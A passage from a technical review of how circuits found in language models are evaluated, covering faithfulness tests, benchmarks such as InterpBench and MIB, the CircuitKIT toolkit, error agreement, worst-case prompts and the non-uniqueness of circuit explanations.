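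Testing on held-out prompts helps catch a circuit that fits only the examples used in the search, but these prompts usually come from the same template as those examples. Punzo and colleagues first tested each circuit on held-out pairs that the model got right. They then tested the same circuits on passive sentences from another dataset, where the possible continuations were names instead of common nouns. The four full models were 84% to 94% accurate on these sentences, but their circuits were 5% to 52% accurate.

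### Circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and exact scores

A 2024 comparison by Hanna and colleagues made this test the standard for gradient-based methods. They scored every edge of GPT-2 small with EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching, then built circuits from each set of scores with the same greedy search. When no circuit was faithful at 1,000 edges, they went up to 2,000. Exact patching has no estimation error, so its circuits show how well the greedy search can do when the scores are right.

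| Task | Example | *b*, *b′* | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | 3.80, 0.03 | Exact scores soon exceed 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | 0.88, −3.22 | Both gradient methods trail exact scores up to 500 edges, but exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" → a later year | 0.81, −0.46 | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
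| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | 6.12, −6.72 | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | 0.16, −0.16 | EAP stays completely unfaithful until 1,000 edges |
| Category naming | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | 0.21, −0.07 | EAP is about halfway at 2,000 edges; EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1 |

(The output measure is the logit difference for IOI, gender bias and capital–country, and a difference in probabilities for the other three.)

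On IOI, the methods differ only in their edge scores, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.8 comes from errors in the gradient estimates. The gap appeared when Hanna and colleagues scored edges by logit difference but not when they used KL divergence. On subject–verb agreement, where EAP missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer, pruning still removed 193 of the 1,000 edges in EAP's circuit, compared with 84 in EAP-IG's.

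The faithfulness scores for the last two tasks call for some caution because *b* and *b′* are close together. In category naming they differ by 0.28, so a change of 0.05 in the probability difference moves the score by 0.18, compared with 0.04 in Greater-Than.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the comparison of EAP with EAP-IG on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task. EAP-IG found the more faithful circuits wherever the two methods clearly differed. The complete failure on subject–verb agreement did not recur, although they did not test very small circuits. Exact patching required too much compute at this scale, so they could not measure how much faithfulness EAP-IG still loses to estimation error in larger models.

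### Overlap is a poor substitute

Earlier work mostly judged a discovery method by how much its circuit overlapped with a manually found one. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the manual circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0% for IOI and 51% for Greater-Than. Overlap counts every component equally, but a circuit can fail because it lacks a single edge.

Hanna and colleagues also asked whether overlap between two circuits means that their tasks share a mechanism. They took nine tasks (the six above, two variants of Greater-Than, and naming the capital of a given country) and ran each task's circuit on all the others. Across all pairs, component overlap correlated with faithfulness at 0.86. Much of that correlation comes from circuits with almost nothing in common, which fail on each other's tasks, and nearly identical circuits, which succeed.

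Moderate overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether each would work on the other's task. The circuits for category naming and capital–country shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capital–country, but the capital–country circuit scored only 0.2 on category naming. The circuits for the price and number-sequence variants of Greater-Than shared 64%, and each worked well on the other's task. Hanna and colleagues suggest that researchers publish every edge's score with a circuit, so that later comparisons can give more weight to the edges that matter.

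### Completeness and necessity

To test completeness, Wang and colleagues removed the same components from the circuit and the full model. Hanna and colleagues think this test takes a lot of computation and see no principled way to choose which components to remove, so they could not show that their own circuits were complete.

As a more practical check, Punzo and colleagues deleted the animacy circuit's edges from the graph and ran the search again, which should have found any independent backup. They found no strong backup in any of the four models, whether they deleted the whole circuit or only its most important edges. However, this check would miss a backup that shares an essential edge with the main circuit, because deleting that edge disables both. In these circuits, the edge from the input to the first MLP layer is among the most important, and most alternative routes probably need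 it too.

They also tested necessity by ablating the highest-ranked edges in the otherwise intact model. Removing the top 20 edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. This shows that the edges are necessary for animacy, but not that they are specific to it. Testing specificity would require ablating the same edges and measuring performance on an unrelated task.

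### Random circuits of equal size

A circuit's score means little if any circuit of the same size would do as well, so many studies now compare circuits with random ones. At the size where each animacy circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than a random set of edges, so the random sets recovered almost nothing.

A circuit can easily outperform randomly drawn edges, because random edges may leave many components without a clean input. Those components then can't carry information from the prompt to the logits, however important they are individually. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made the comparison harder by building random circuits from complete paths. They started at the embedding, followed random edges to the logits, and added more such paths until the circuit had the required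 number of edges.

They also compared each circuit with much larger random circuits. The manual circuits for IOI and Greater-Than were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The circuits for induction and docstring completion beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. If a circuit contains everything that matters, a random circuit should match its faithfulness only if it includes that whole circuit. The results roughly followed this pattern, most closely for induction.

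Knocking out the circuit gave less clear results. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing an equal number of edges from the rest of the model. But for IOI and Greater-Than, giving the circuit corrupted activations did more damage than corrupting the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly when the knockout uses corrupted activations.

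### Three stricter tests

Shi and colleagues also turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests, which they applied to four circuits found by hand in trained models and to two models compiled with Tracr.

| Test | What an ideal circuit should do | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Score higher than the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts | Both compiled models |
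| Independence | Leave behind, once removed, a model whose scores are unrelated to the original's | Both compiled models, induction |
| Minimality | Contain only edges that matter more than most randomly added ones | Both compiled models, induction, docstring |

To decide how small an effect is negligible in the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and measured the change in the score. They repeated this 10,000 times for IOI and Greater-Than. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if they can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that removing it has a larger effect than 90% of these random removals. They correct for the number of edges tested.

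The manual IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three tests. Removing about half of the Greater-Than edges or about 20% of the IOI edges did not reduce faithfulness. In early benchmarks, ACDC recovered only about a quarter of the edges in the manual Greater-Than circuit, but if half of those edges do nothing, ACDC was right to leave out many of the edges it appeared to miss.

Failing the equivalence test is weaker evidence against a circuit, because the test uses only which of the two scores is higher, not by how much. A circuit fails if it scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests when there is too little evidence to reject it, so a small dataset makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often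 these two tests miss a bad circuit.

### Models with known circuits

All of these tests measure only a circuit's behaviour. Compiled models allow a comparison with the true circuit, but most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of trained models. As a compromise, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained by gradient descent to implement a circuit chosen in advance.

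They start from a known algorithm and assign each of its steps to a component of a new transformer. Some components get no step. Training then rewards the transformer for three things:

1. It gives the right answer.
2. When an assigned component receives its activation from another input, the output changes as it would if the same step of the algorithm received that input.
3. When an unassigned component receives its activation from another input, the output stays the same.

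They added the third condition to an earlier training method. Without it, unassigned components still affected the output, so the intended circuit was not the model's actual circuit. Of the 86 models, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit in six layers of four heads each. The circuits are correct under resample and mean ablation. Under zero ablation, some components outside the circuits also affect the output, so whether a circuit is correct depends on the type of ablation, even when the model was trained to implement that circuit.

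Since the true edges are known, Gupta and colleagues can score a method by how well it separates them from false ones. They use the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge outranks a randomly chosen false one. If two true edges score 0.9 and 0.4 and three false edges score 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the true edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC covers all possible cut-offs, so it doesn't show whether a researcher would choose a good one.

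On the 16 models in the main evaluation, ACDC significantly outperformed plain EAP and methods that learn a mask over components or edges. EAP-IG was the only method that did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a comparison on only 16 models could easily have missed a moderate difference.

EAP probably did poorly because the gradients in these models were very small. This may be because training continued until the models met the second and third conditions perfectly. Ordinary models have a similar problem with saturation, and EAP-IG's averaging helps in both cases. But if the training procedure makes saturation unusually severe, the benchmark will exaggerate EAP's weakness. Each model also performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many.

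### The MIB benchmark

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers a common way to test methods on larger models, because they had been testing new methods on different tasks with different metrics. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus an InterpBench-style model with a known IOI circuit.

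The prompts and their corrupted versions are fixed, and the ranking is based on a private test set. For IOI, this set uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. Some models do too poorly on a task to have a successful behaviour for a circuit to explain. GPT-2 small, for example, answers 92% of the IOI prompts correctly but only 6% of the colour questions.

MIB scores a method rather than a single circuit. The method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and Mueller and colleagues measure the faithfulness *f* of each. They then calculate two areas:

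$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\, dk$$

*C*ₖ is the circuit with a proportion *k* of the edges. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It rewards finding the parts that help the model perform the task. CMD (integrated circuit–model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. It rewards matching the model, which includes finding the parts that work against the right answer.

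Three invented methods show how the scores behave. All three have a faithfulness of 0 at the smallest circuit sizes. Method A reaches 1 at 1% of the edges and stays there, while Method B reaches 1 only at 10%. Method C also reaches 1 at 1%, but rises to 1.2 at 20% and 50% before returning to 1 for the whole model.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.01 |
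| B | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| C | 1.11 | 0.13 |

C ranks first by CPR, because overshoot raises the score, and last by CMD. But C finds a perfectly faithful circuit with a tenth as many edges as B needs. The size axis is linear, so circuits with more than 20% of the edges determine 80% of each score, and those with less than 5% determine about 5%. Most researchers want a circuit with 1% or 2% of the edges, so they should look at the curve as well as the area.

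*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* raises a further objection to CMD. A method that correctly identifies components with negative effects will include them in its circuits, which lowers faithfulness and worsens its CMD. This is a problem for small circuits, which may include a negative head before the heads it counteracts. In larger circuits, the negative heads and the heads they counteract should balance, and a method that omitted the negative heads would overshoot the full model's performance.

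Gradient-based attribution and learned masks did best in the original comparison. The benchmark then became a shared task, or open competition, at the 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes the competition. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), aimed to make circuits more faithful by selecting edges better. Another entry with the same main title combined several discovery methods into ensembles. Both entries address how researchers use the scores as well as how they calculate them.

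*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies RelP, which replaces some gradients with relevance rules, to MIB's integrated-gradients baselines. On Llama 3.1, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two, averaged over three random seeds. The paper takes the competing methods' scores from the original MIB paper, so the comparison leaves out the shared-task entries. It also covers only one model, and RelP's estimates were much less accurate in some models than in others.

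### A panel of checks

By 2026, software had made it practical to run many of these tests together. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a library with 13 discovery methods and six standard checks:

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Causal patching | Faithfulness with corrupted activations outside the circuit |
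| Ablation | Faithfulness with zeros or means outside the circuit |
| Stability | Overlap between circuits from different samples of prompts |
| Robustness | Change in the score on paraphrased or otherwise altered prompts |
| Baselines | Performance compared with random circuits, and with the components that have the largest weights, at equal size |
| Generalisation | Performance on a related task without a new search |

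An optional seventh check repeats the search and measures whether changing the model through the circuit has a consistent effect.

The checks often give conflicting results. The table shows results for six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. The last column gives the share of 15 well-known IOI heads that appear among each method's 15 highest-ranked components. IBCircuit learns a mask, and CD-T traces each component's contribution through the model without gradients.

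| Method | Patching | Zero ablation | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% |

The first three methods score about the same under patching but very differently under zero ablation. CD-T is faithful under both tests but finds none of the known heads. This doesn't necessarily mean it found a different mechanism, because 12 of its top 15 components are MLP layers, which the manual analysis left out, and its full circuit has more than the 15 components compared here. ACDC's low scores are partly due to the set-up, which forced its variable-size circuit into a fixed number of components.

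Seth and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on two tasks in six models. The circuits scored at least 0.91 in all 12 cases under patching, but from 0.24 to 1.00 under zero ablation. The high patching scores are weaker evidence than they seem because the circuits are so large. At the setting used, a circuit keeps about 70% of the components, for example 371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B. Large circuits also overlap more by chance, which raises the stability scores. Circuits from different samples shared 80% to 92% of their combined components, but two random selections of 70% of the components would share about 54%.

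The largest disagreement was over a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 0.85 under patching and −2.61 under zero ablation. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the model's preference for complying with harmful requests was stronger than its normal preference for complying with harmless ones. Cutting negative scores off at 0 would hide this reversal, so CircuitKIT reports them with their sign.

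A high patching score also doesn't guarantee that a circuit will be useful for changing the model. Seth and colleagues used ten ways of ranking components to decide which 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to delete, then tested the smaller models on yes-or-no questions. Rankings with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). The model kept 57% of its original accuracy with EAP-IG's ranking and 99% with IBCircuit's. The experiment used only one model, one task and one random seed, but it is a good reason to test circuits directly on their intended use.

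### Giving up gradient estimates

Some researchers return to exact patching when approximate methods produce circuits with poor faithfulness. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied why language models produce the wrong number of closing brackets in code, using seven models that ranged from GPT-2 small to three models with about 7 billion parameters. In preliminary work, EAP and similar methods did not produce circuits with reasonable faithfulness, so the researchers patched each attention head instead.

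To limit the computation, they searched only for heads and left every MLP layer in the circuit. The largest models have 1,024 heads, few enough to patch one at a time. They counted a circuit as faithful if it scored at least 0.9 on average. A circuit made of whole heads and all the MLP layers passes more easily than one made of selected edges, because it keeps connections without testing whether each one is needed. Their threshold is therefore not necessarily stricter than the usual 0.85.

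The exact circuits were still not a reliable guide to improving the models. The researchers amplified the highest-ranked heads to try to make the models choose the right brackets. This worked in models with more than a billion parameters but not in the smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten heads that write directly towards the right answer raised accuracy to about 100%. Also amplifying five heads from earlier in the circuit lowered it to 4%. Those five heads may still be necessary for the task, even though amplifying them reduced accuracy.

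### What to do when a circuit fails

A low score may be due to the test, the edge scores or the way the search combined them. Checking the test first is quickest. The full graph should score 1 and the empty one 0, *b* and *b′* should be far apart, and the circuit should still have edges after pruning. If the scores on individual prompts fall into two groups, the dataset may contain two tasks that need separate circuits.

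The next step is to test circuits of many sizes. A score that rises steadily with size suggests that the cut-off was too strict. If the score stays near 0 and then jumps, the ranking probably placed an essential edge too low.

Restoring edges in groups can find such an edge without patching all of them. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could restore all the edges into one block at a time, and then those into the logits, which takes 13 runs for each prompt pair. If the score jumps when the edges into the first block are restored, the researcher can then test each of those 49 edges, for a total of 62 runs, compared with 32,491 for the whole model. This would find the edge from the embedding to the first MLP layer that EAP missed in subject–verb agreement, provided the researcher restores the groups before pruning deletes the heads that depend on that edge. The method fails if the circuit lacks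 edges in two different groups and needs both, so the researcher may also have to restore pairs of groups.

If no single edge explains the failure, exact scores help distinguish the remaining causes. On a large model, the researcher can limit the calculation to attention heads or to a small set of prompts.

| Result | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit from exact scores passes, but one from estimates fails | Errors in the estimates | Use EAP-IG or a better correction, and verify more edges |
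| Both circuits fail | Interactions or redundancy between edges | Search with ACDC or a learned mask, which test edges together |
| The score is well above 1 | Missing edges that work against the answer | Rank by absolute score and restore the strongest of them |
| The average is good, but prompts differ widely | Several mechanisms in one dataset | Group the prompts and search again |
| The circuit passes under only one ablation | The circuit relies on information that the other ablation removes | State what the circuit takes as given, or search with the other ablation |

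Each time the researcher revises the circuit based partly on its score on the held-out prompts, those prompts become a slightly less independent test. The final version therefore needs to be tested on new prompts.

Sometimes only a large circuit passes the faithfulness test. Three of the four animacy circuits needed 7% to 13% of the model's connections to reach 85% faithfulness, far more than the 1% to 2% that Hanna and colleagues aimed for. Punzo and colleagues reported the larger circuits and concluded that the models handle animacy in a more distributed way than tasks like IOI. This result is more informative than a small circuit that fails the test.

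## When a faithful circuit still misrepresents the model

A faithfulness score is an average, usually over prompts that the model mostly gets right. A circuit can therefore score well even if its output differs from the model's whenever the model makes a mistake, or is far off on a small share of ordinary prompts. Even if a circuit matches the model on every prompt, many other circuits may too, and the search might have returned one of them if the researcher had sampled different prompts.

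### The model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Of 100,000 generated IOI prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong one of the two names on 884. Zhang and colleagues ran each circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the prompts that the model got right. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives, and error agreement is the same measure for the model's wrong answers.

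GPT-2 small makes so few mistakes on these prompts that whether a circuit reproduces them barely affects the overall average. A circuit that always chose the right name would match GPT-2 small on 99.1% of the prompts without reproducing any of the model's mistakes.

The table gives correct agreement first and error agreement second.

| Circuit | Size | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
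| Manual | 26 heads | 99.5%, 15.2% | 91.2%, 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3%, 11.8% | 91.5%, 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1%, 41.7% | 97.8%, 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3%, 11.4% | 93.7%, 17.6% |

A circuit that chose between the names at random would reproduce half of the model's mistakes. Most of these circuits reproduce fewer, so they often solve the task on prompts where the model fails. The three automated searches were all designed to match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts the model got wrong, and did not specifically reward correct answers. EAP-IG came closest to matching the model, but its circuit keeps a fifth of the model's edges.

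One possible explanation is that the search data included too few mistakes. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on the model's errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on its correct answers. Since errors make up less than 1% of IOI prompts, the new circuit disagrees with the model far more often overall than the original one. The gap also appears where mistakes are common. Gemma-2 2B gets 38% of the training questions wrong in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges kept 80.3% of the right answers but only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

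Another possibility is that the model's wrong answers beat the right ones by only a small logit margin, so a small difference between the circuit and the model can reverse the choice. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model preferred by a similar margin. The pairing made little difference on IOI, where the manual circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the paired correct answers and 14.8% of the errors under mean ablation. Small margins explain much more on ARC-Challenge. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's edges reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the paired ones, a lower share than the 54.9% for errors.

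The gap also vanished for one docstring circuit. The small model used for that task chooses among 14 parameter names and is wrong on 35% of prompts. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit of 500 edges reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. But a gap can also shrink because a circuit reproduces fewer of the model's right answers. For the manual docstring circuit, the gap shrank from 41 points under mean ablation to 8 under resample ablation, mainly because the share of right answers it reproduced fell from 77% to 47%.

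#### Restoring the heads behind the mistakes

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the manual IOI circuit leaves out. That circuit keeps each head only at certain token positions, so they considered 3,574 other combinations of a head and a position. At each step, they used gradients to pick promising additions, then measured their effect exactly. The search rewarded reproduced errors, penalised a loss of more than half a point in correct agreement, and applied a small penalty for each addition.

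The search ended with 63 additions to the circuit. The model got 225 of 26,000 new prompts wrong. On those 225, the additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 14.2% to 75.1%, while on the prompts the model got right, agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's mistakes and 106 fewer of its right answers.

Two controls suggest that the particular heads matter. Random additions with the same structure reached only 17% to 41% error agreement. Zhang and colleagues also raised the logit of the repeated name until the manual circuit lost as many right answers as the larger circuit had. This reproduced only 20% of the errors, because it made the circuit wrong more often without making it wrong on the same prompts as the model. However, 63 additions are a lot for a circuit of 26 heads, and on another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement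 fell by 0.85 points, more than the search was meant to allow.

The added heads also show how some of the mistakes arise. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone. GPT-2 small wrongly answers "Courtney", but the manual circuit answers "Sara". Normally, the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers away from the repeated name. The added heads carry information about the object (the bone), which changes the S-inhibition heads' signal and leads the name movers to copy the wrong name. When Zhang and colleagues patched only this changed signal into the manual circuit, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered mistakes.

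They also replaced the information the added heads read from the object with the information for "snack". This corrected 107 of the 137 answers. When they held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed during the replacement, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so these heads carry much of the object's influence. A smaller effect begins in the first block, where five heads change how the name movers find the right name. Patching in this change alone reproduced 35 mistakes.

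Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small succeeds at the task. Their manual circuit can reasonably leave out the causes of the model's failures if the aim is to understand how the model identifies the recipient. But it doesn't help someone who wants to diagnose a wrong answer, because the circuit usually gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one. Reproducing the error is also only a minimum requirement, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

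### Worst-case prompts

A circuit can also fail on prompts that the model handles well. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the prompts on which published circuits differ most from the model. It ran the manually discovered circuits for IOI, docstring completion and Greater-Than on a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts each, and measured the KL divergence between each circuit's output and the model's.

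They did this with two kinds of prompt pairs. In matched pairs, the corrupted prompt keeps details such as the place and the object. In mixed pairs, the replacement activations can come from any corrupted prompt in the dataset. Each table cell gives the mean, 99th percentile and maximum.

| Circuit | Matched pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59, 2.49, 8.83 | 5.15, 9.25, 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38, 4.57, 9.97 | 3.91, 8.03, 12.07 |
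| Greater-Than | 0.08, 0.33, 0.60 | 2.09, 4.23, 5.31 |

With matched pairs, the IOI circuit does much worse on a few prompts than on a typical one. In one of them, Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The prompt looks ordinary, and the model correctly answers "Stephen", but the circuit ranks "Jacob" far above "Stephen". Miller and colleagues' retest had already shown that this circuit's scores vary widely between prompts.

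The circuit does worse on mixed pairs, and the IOI results are poor on average, not only in the worst cases. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this test because the published explanation gives the place and the object no role in choosing the name, so replacing them should do no harm if the explanation is complete. The heads that Zhang and colleagues restored two years later suggest that it isn't, since information about the object reaches the S-inhibition heads.

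The IOI prompts on which the circuit does worst often mention kisses or necklaces, and grouping all the prompts by object confirmed that it does especially badly on these two. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. But the dataset contains only eight objects, and basketballs appear among the worst cases too. Zhang and colleagues also did not identify which property of the object matters.

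The other two circuits fail for reasons that are easier to see. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs share one corrupted prompt, which has a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicts "file", which does not appear in the clean prompt. Resample ablation introduced this word through components outside the circuit. For Greater-Than, the worst pair combines a clean prompt about 1694, which allows only the years 95 to 99, with a corrupted prompt about 1601, which allows almost any year. Even in the ten worst mixed pairs, the circuit and the model have the same most likely answer.

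#### How many prompts a worst-case test needs

The largest difference in a random sample only shows that the true worst case is at least that bad. A researcher can make a firmer statement about a percentile. Each randomly drawn prompt has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile, so the chance that 59 independent prompts all do so is

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

With about 95% confidence, the largest of the 59 values is at or above the 95th percentile, so at most one prompt in twenty is worse. This bound can be very loose, because the largest value may be far above the percentile. The sample's 96th percentile gives a tighter bound but requires 1,282 prompts for the same confidence. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence requires 31,236 prompts if the safety margin is 0.05 percentage points.

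These numbers hold only if the prompts are independent. The million mixed pairs are not independent, because they combine the same 1,000 clean prompts with the same 1,000 corrupted ones. The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt the researcher sampled, so it does not cover objects missing from the template's list.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

A circuit that reproduces every one of a model's answers, right and wrong, may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a tiny exclusive-or network, then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

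A reading interprets each neuron as a logic gate by treating one range of its activations as 0 and another as 1. The same neuron can fit different gates depending on how the ranges are chosen. Exclusive-or, for example, can be built as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activations matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm. In each match, changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons.

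As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them down to one.

Language models may have fewer alternative explanations. The best reason to hope so is that training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model uses the same components for far more tasks than that. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers have only three neurons each, so we can't conclude much about transformers from either result.

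### Different circuits, one computation

Makou and colleagues examined what differences between circuits mean in trained language models. They ran ACDC three separate times for each of five conditions in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. Four conditions use tokens from different frequency bands in the training data, and the fifth mixes them. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, after which the model should produce the target.

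In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The difference is statistically reliable, so token frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps, but repeating the search with a new sample of tokens has a much larger effect.

#### Running each circuit under other conditions

To test whether the structural differences matter, Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on prompts from every other condition. In all five models, average accuracy on the other conditions was only 2 to 3 percentage points lower than on the circuit's own condition. If each band had its own mechanism, the drop should have been much larger.

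The average hides a substantial difference in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits found with rarer tokens were 92% accurate on more common ones, but only 72% accurate in the reverse case. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the searches with rarer tokens kept more edges. That is consistent with the model using one mechanism, which ACDC prunes more heavily in some runs than in others, but the gap in accuracy means that the circuits are not fully interchangeable in practice.

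The researchers next sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions shared them. The edges common to all five recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. In the larger models, the shared core that recovers nearly all of the accuracy is the set of edges found in at least three conditions. A strict intersection loses too much if a model has several usable routes and each search keeps a different selection, because it drops a useful edge whenever even one search keeps an alternative instead.

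In a further test, Makou and colleagues added edges that they describe as specific to one band to the strict core and measured the gain in accuracy:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

In Pythia-1.4B the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 points, an efficiency of 97%. The other models ranged from 81% to 96%.

These figures are probably weaker evidence than they look. In every model, the gain on the edges' own condition equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet Makou and colleagues report that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added all of a circuit's remaining edges, including those shared by three or four conditions. Shared edges are bound to help on more than one condition. The direct comparison of whole circuits does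 not have this problem.

Another experiment does not depend on the discovered circuits. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position of one prompt with the residual stream from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and this rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts used tokens from the same band. The models therefore seem to represent the answer in the same form for rare and common tokens.

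The main result also held for EAP-IG. It selected quite different edges from ACDC, but its circuits showed no consistent advantage on their own band either. At the size of the ACDC circuits, EAP-IG's circuits were at most 15% accurate in the four larger models, and they needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy.

#### A task with two known mechanisms

A transfer test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would detect a real one. Makou and colleagues therefore designed a task with two rules, selected by a cue at the start of the prompt, and trained small transformers on it. Under one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the query word and copy the word after it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

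Seven of the ten transformers learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised table, and disabling the MLPs had the reverse effect. These tests, done before any search for circuits, established that the two rules used different components.

In these six models, the same search and tests gave a very different result:

| Comparison | Shared edges | Accuracy after transfer |
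|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 79% | about 100% |
| Circuits for different rules | 21% | 58% |

Guessing gives 50%, because the test compares only the two rules' answers. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are as distinct as these. It is unknown whether it would detect two mechanisms that share many heads in a pretrained model. Each edge in these circuits is also included at all token positions or at none, so two bands that use an edge at different positions would look alike.

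A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits worked about as well on other bands as on their own, and only Pythia-410M's circuits did reliably better on their own bands, by 1.9 percentage points.

#### Why keeping extra edges inflates accuracy

Accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 percentage points when Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the strict core's components instead of only the core's own edges. It rose because this more lenient test restores many more edges. For example, a head in the first block has 392 outgoing edges in their graph, and if the search selects just one of them, the test also restores the other 391.

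The core lacks most of the connections the task needs, but it includes many of the right components, so restoring all their outgoing edges repairs it. This restores many of the edges the separate searches disagreed on. The lenient test therefore makes an incomplete circuit look complete and hides differences between circuits that a researcher may be trying to compare.

### Circuits that change with the data

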